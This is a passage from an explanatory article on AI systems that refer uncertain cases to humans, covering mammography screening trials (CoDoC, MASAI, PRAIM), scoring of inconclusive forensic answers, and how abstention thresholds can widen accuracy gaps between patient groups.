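CoDoC, which researchers at Google presented in 2023, uses past cases to learn at which AI scores clinicians have been more accurate than the AI, and refers cases with those scores to clinicians. This is in line with Mozannar and Sontag's rule, and doesn't assume that the uncertain cases have scores in the middle of the range. On past mammograms from Britain, where two radiologists normally read each scan and a third settles disagreements, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms for the same number of missed cancers. It would also have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

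Both studies simulated referrals using old scans that radiologists had already read under the usual rules. In practice, radiologists would see only the harder cases and would know that a computer had flagged them as hard. That could make the radiologists more attentive or more inclined to recall women for further tests, but these studies can't show which.

Later trials changed how radiologists worked. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI sent most scans to one radiologist and the highest-risk ones to two. Radiologists also saw its risk scores and marks on suspicious areas.

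| MASAI trial | Ordinary screening | Screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scan readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The number of readings fell by 44%. The last row, published in 2026, is the best check on missed cancers. The difference could be due to chance, but it was enough for the researchers to conclude that screening with AI was no worse.

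PRAIM, a study of over 460,000 women at 12 German screening sites, came closer to Leibig and colleagues' design. The AI labelled 57% of the scans it processed as normal, warned radiologists when they were about to dismiss a scan it had rated highly suspicious, and left the others unlabelled. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women when they used it. They chose when to use it, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

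In both MASAI and PRAIM, a radiologist still read every scan. The studies therefore show that AI can usefully direct radiologists' attention, but not that it can safely decide cases alone, as it did for 63% of cases in Leibig and colleagues' simulation. Both studies changed the workflow but not how referrals were scored, so they can't show whether a higher penalty for referring would have made the AI or the radiologists refer less.

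The forensic and medical evidence has the same gap. There seems to be no study in which a laboratory or clinic began to count non-answers as errors and then recorded what its staff did. The three firearms error rates and Schuetz and colleagues' new table come from re-scoring decisions that people or machines had already made. The Houston comparison did observe behaviour, but the examiners' awareness of the test varied while the scoring rule stayed the same. Neuman and colleagues warn that banning inconclusives could lead to errors. Their prediction that examiners would guess if non-answers counted as errors, which others share, rests on decision theory and evidence from exams.

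### Patients who get fewer answers

A referral system can also be accurate overall while serving some patients worse than others. Suppose a system reads scans for two groups of 100 patients each and uses the same confidence cutoff for both, referring any case that falls below it.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76 | 47 |
| Wrong | 4 | 3 |
| Referred | 20 | 50 |
| Errors among answered cases | 5% | 6% |
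| Right answers among all cases | 76% | 47% |

The error rates among answered cases are nearly equal, so selective risk alone would show little difference between the groups. But half of group 2 has to wait for a clinician, compared with a fifth of group 1. If the wait is two weeks, the average delay is one week in group 2 and under three days in group 1. Whether this is unfair depends on how long the wait is and how good the clinician is. Referral may even help group 2 if the clinician is much better than the system. Forcing the system to answer equally often for both groups would give group 2 quicker results but more mistakes.

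Abstention can also make the answers a model does give less accurate for some groups. Erik Jones and colleagues showed this in 2021 with five image and text datasets, including one of chest X-rays. Raising the confidence cutoff improved average accuracy, but it often widened the accuracy gap between groups, and in some groups accuracy fell.

This happens when a model is confidently wrong about a group. In the X-ray data, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the researchers grouped patients partly by whether the image showed a medical device such as a tube. If fluid and devices usually appear together, a model may learn to treat devices as a sign of fluid. It will then be confident that a patient without a device has no fluid, even when there is some. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 such patients right, and a higher cutoff removes 40 of the right answers but only 10 of the 40 wrong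 ones. Accuracy among the remaining cases falls from 60% to 40%.

A higher cutoff can't solve that problem. Jones and colleagues had more success changing the model. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, raising the cutoff improved accuracy in all groups.
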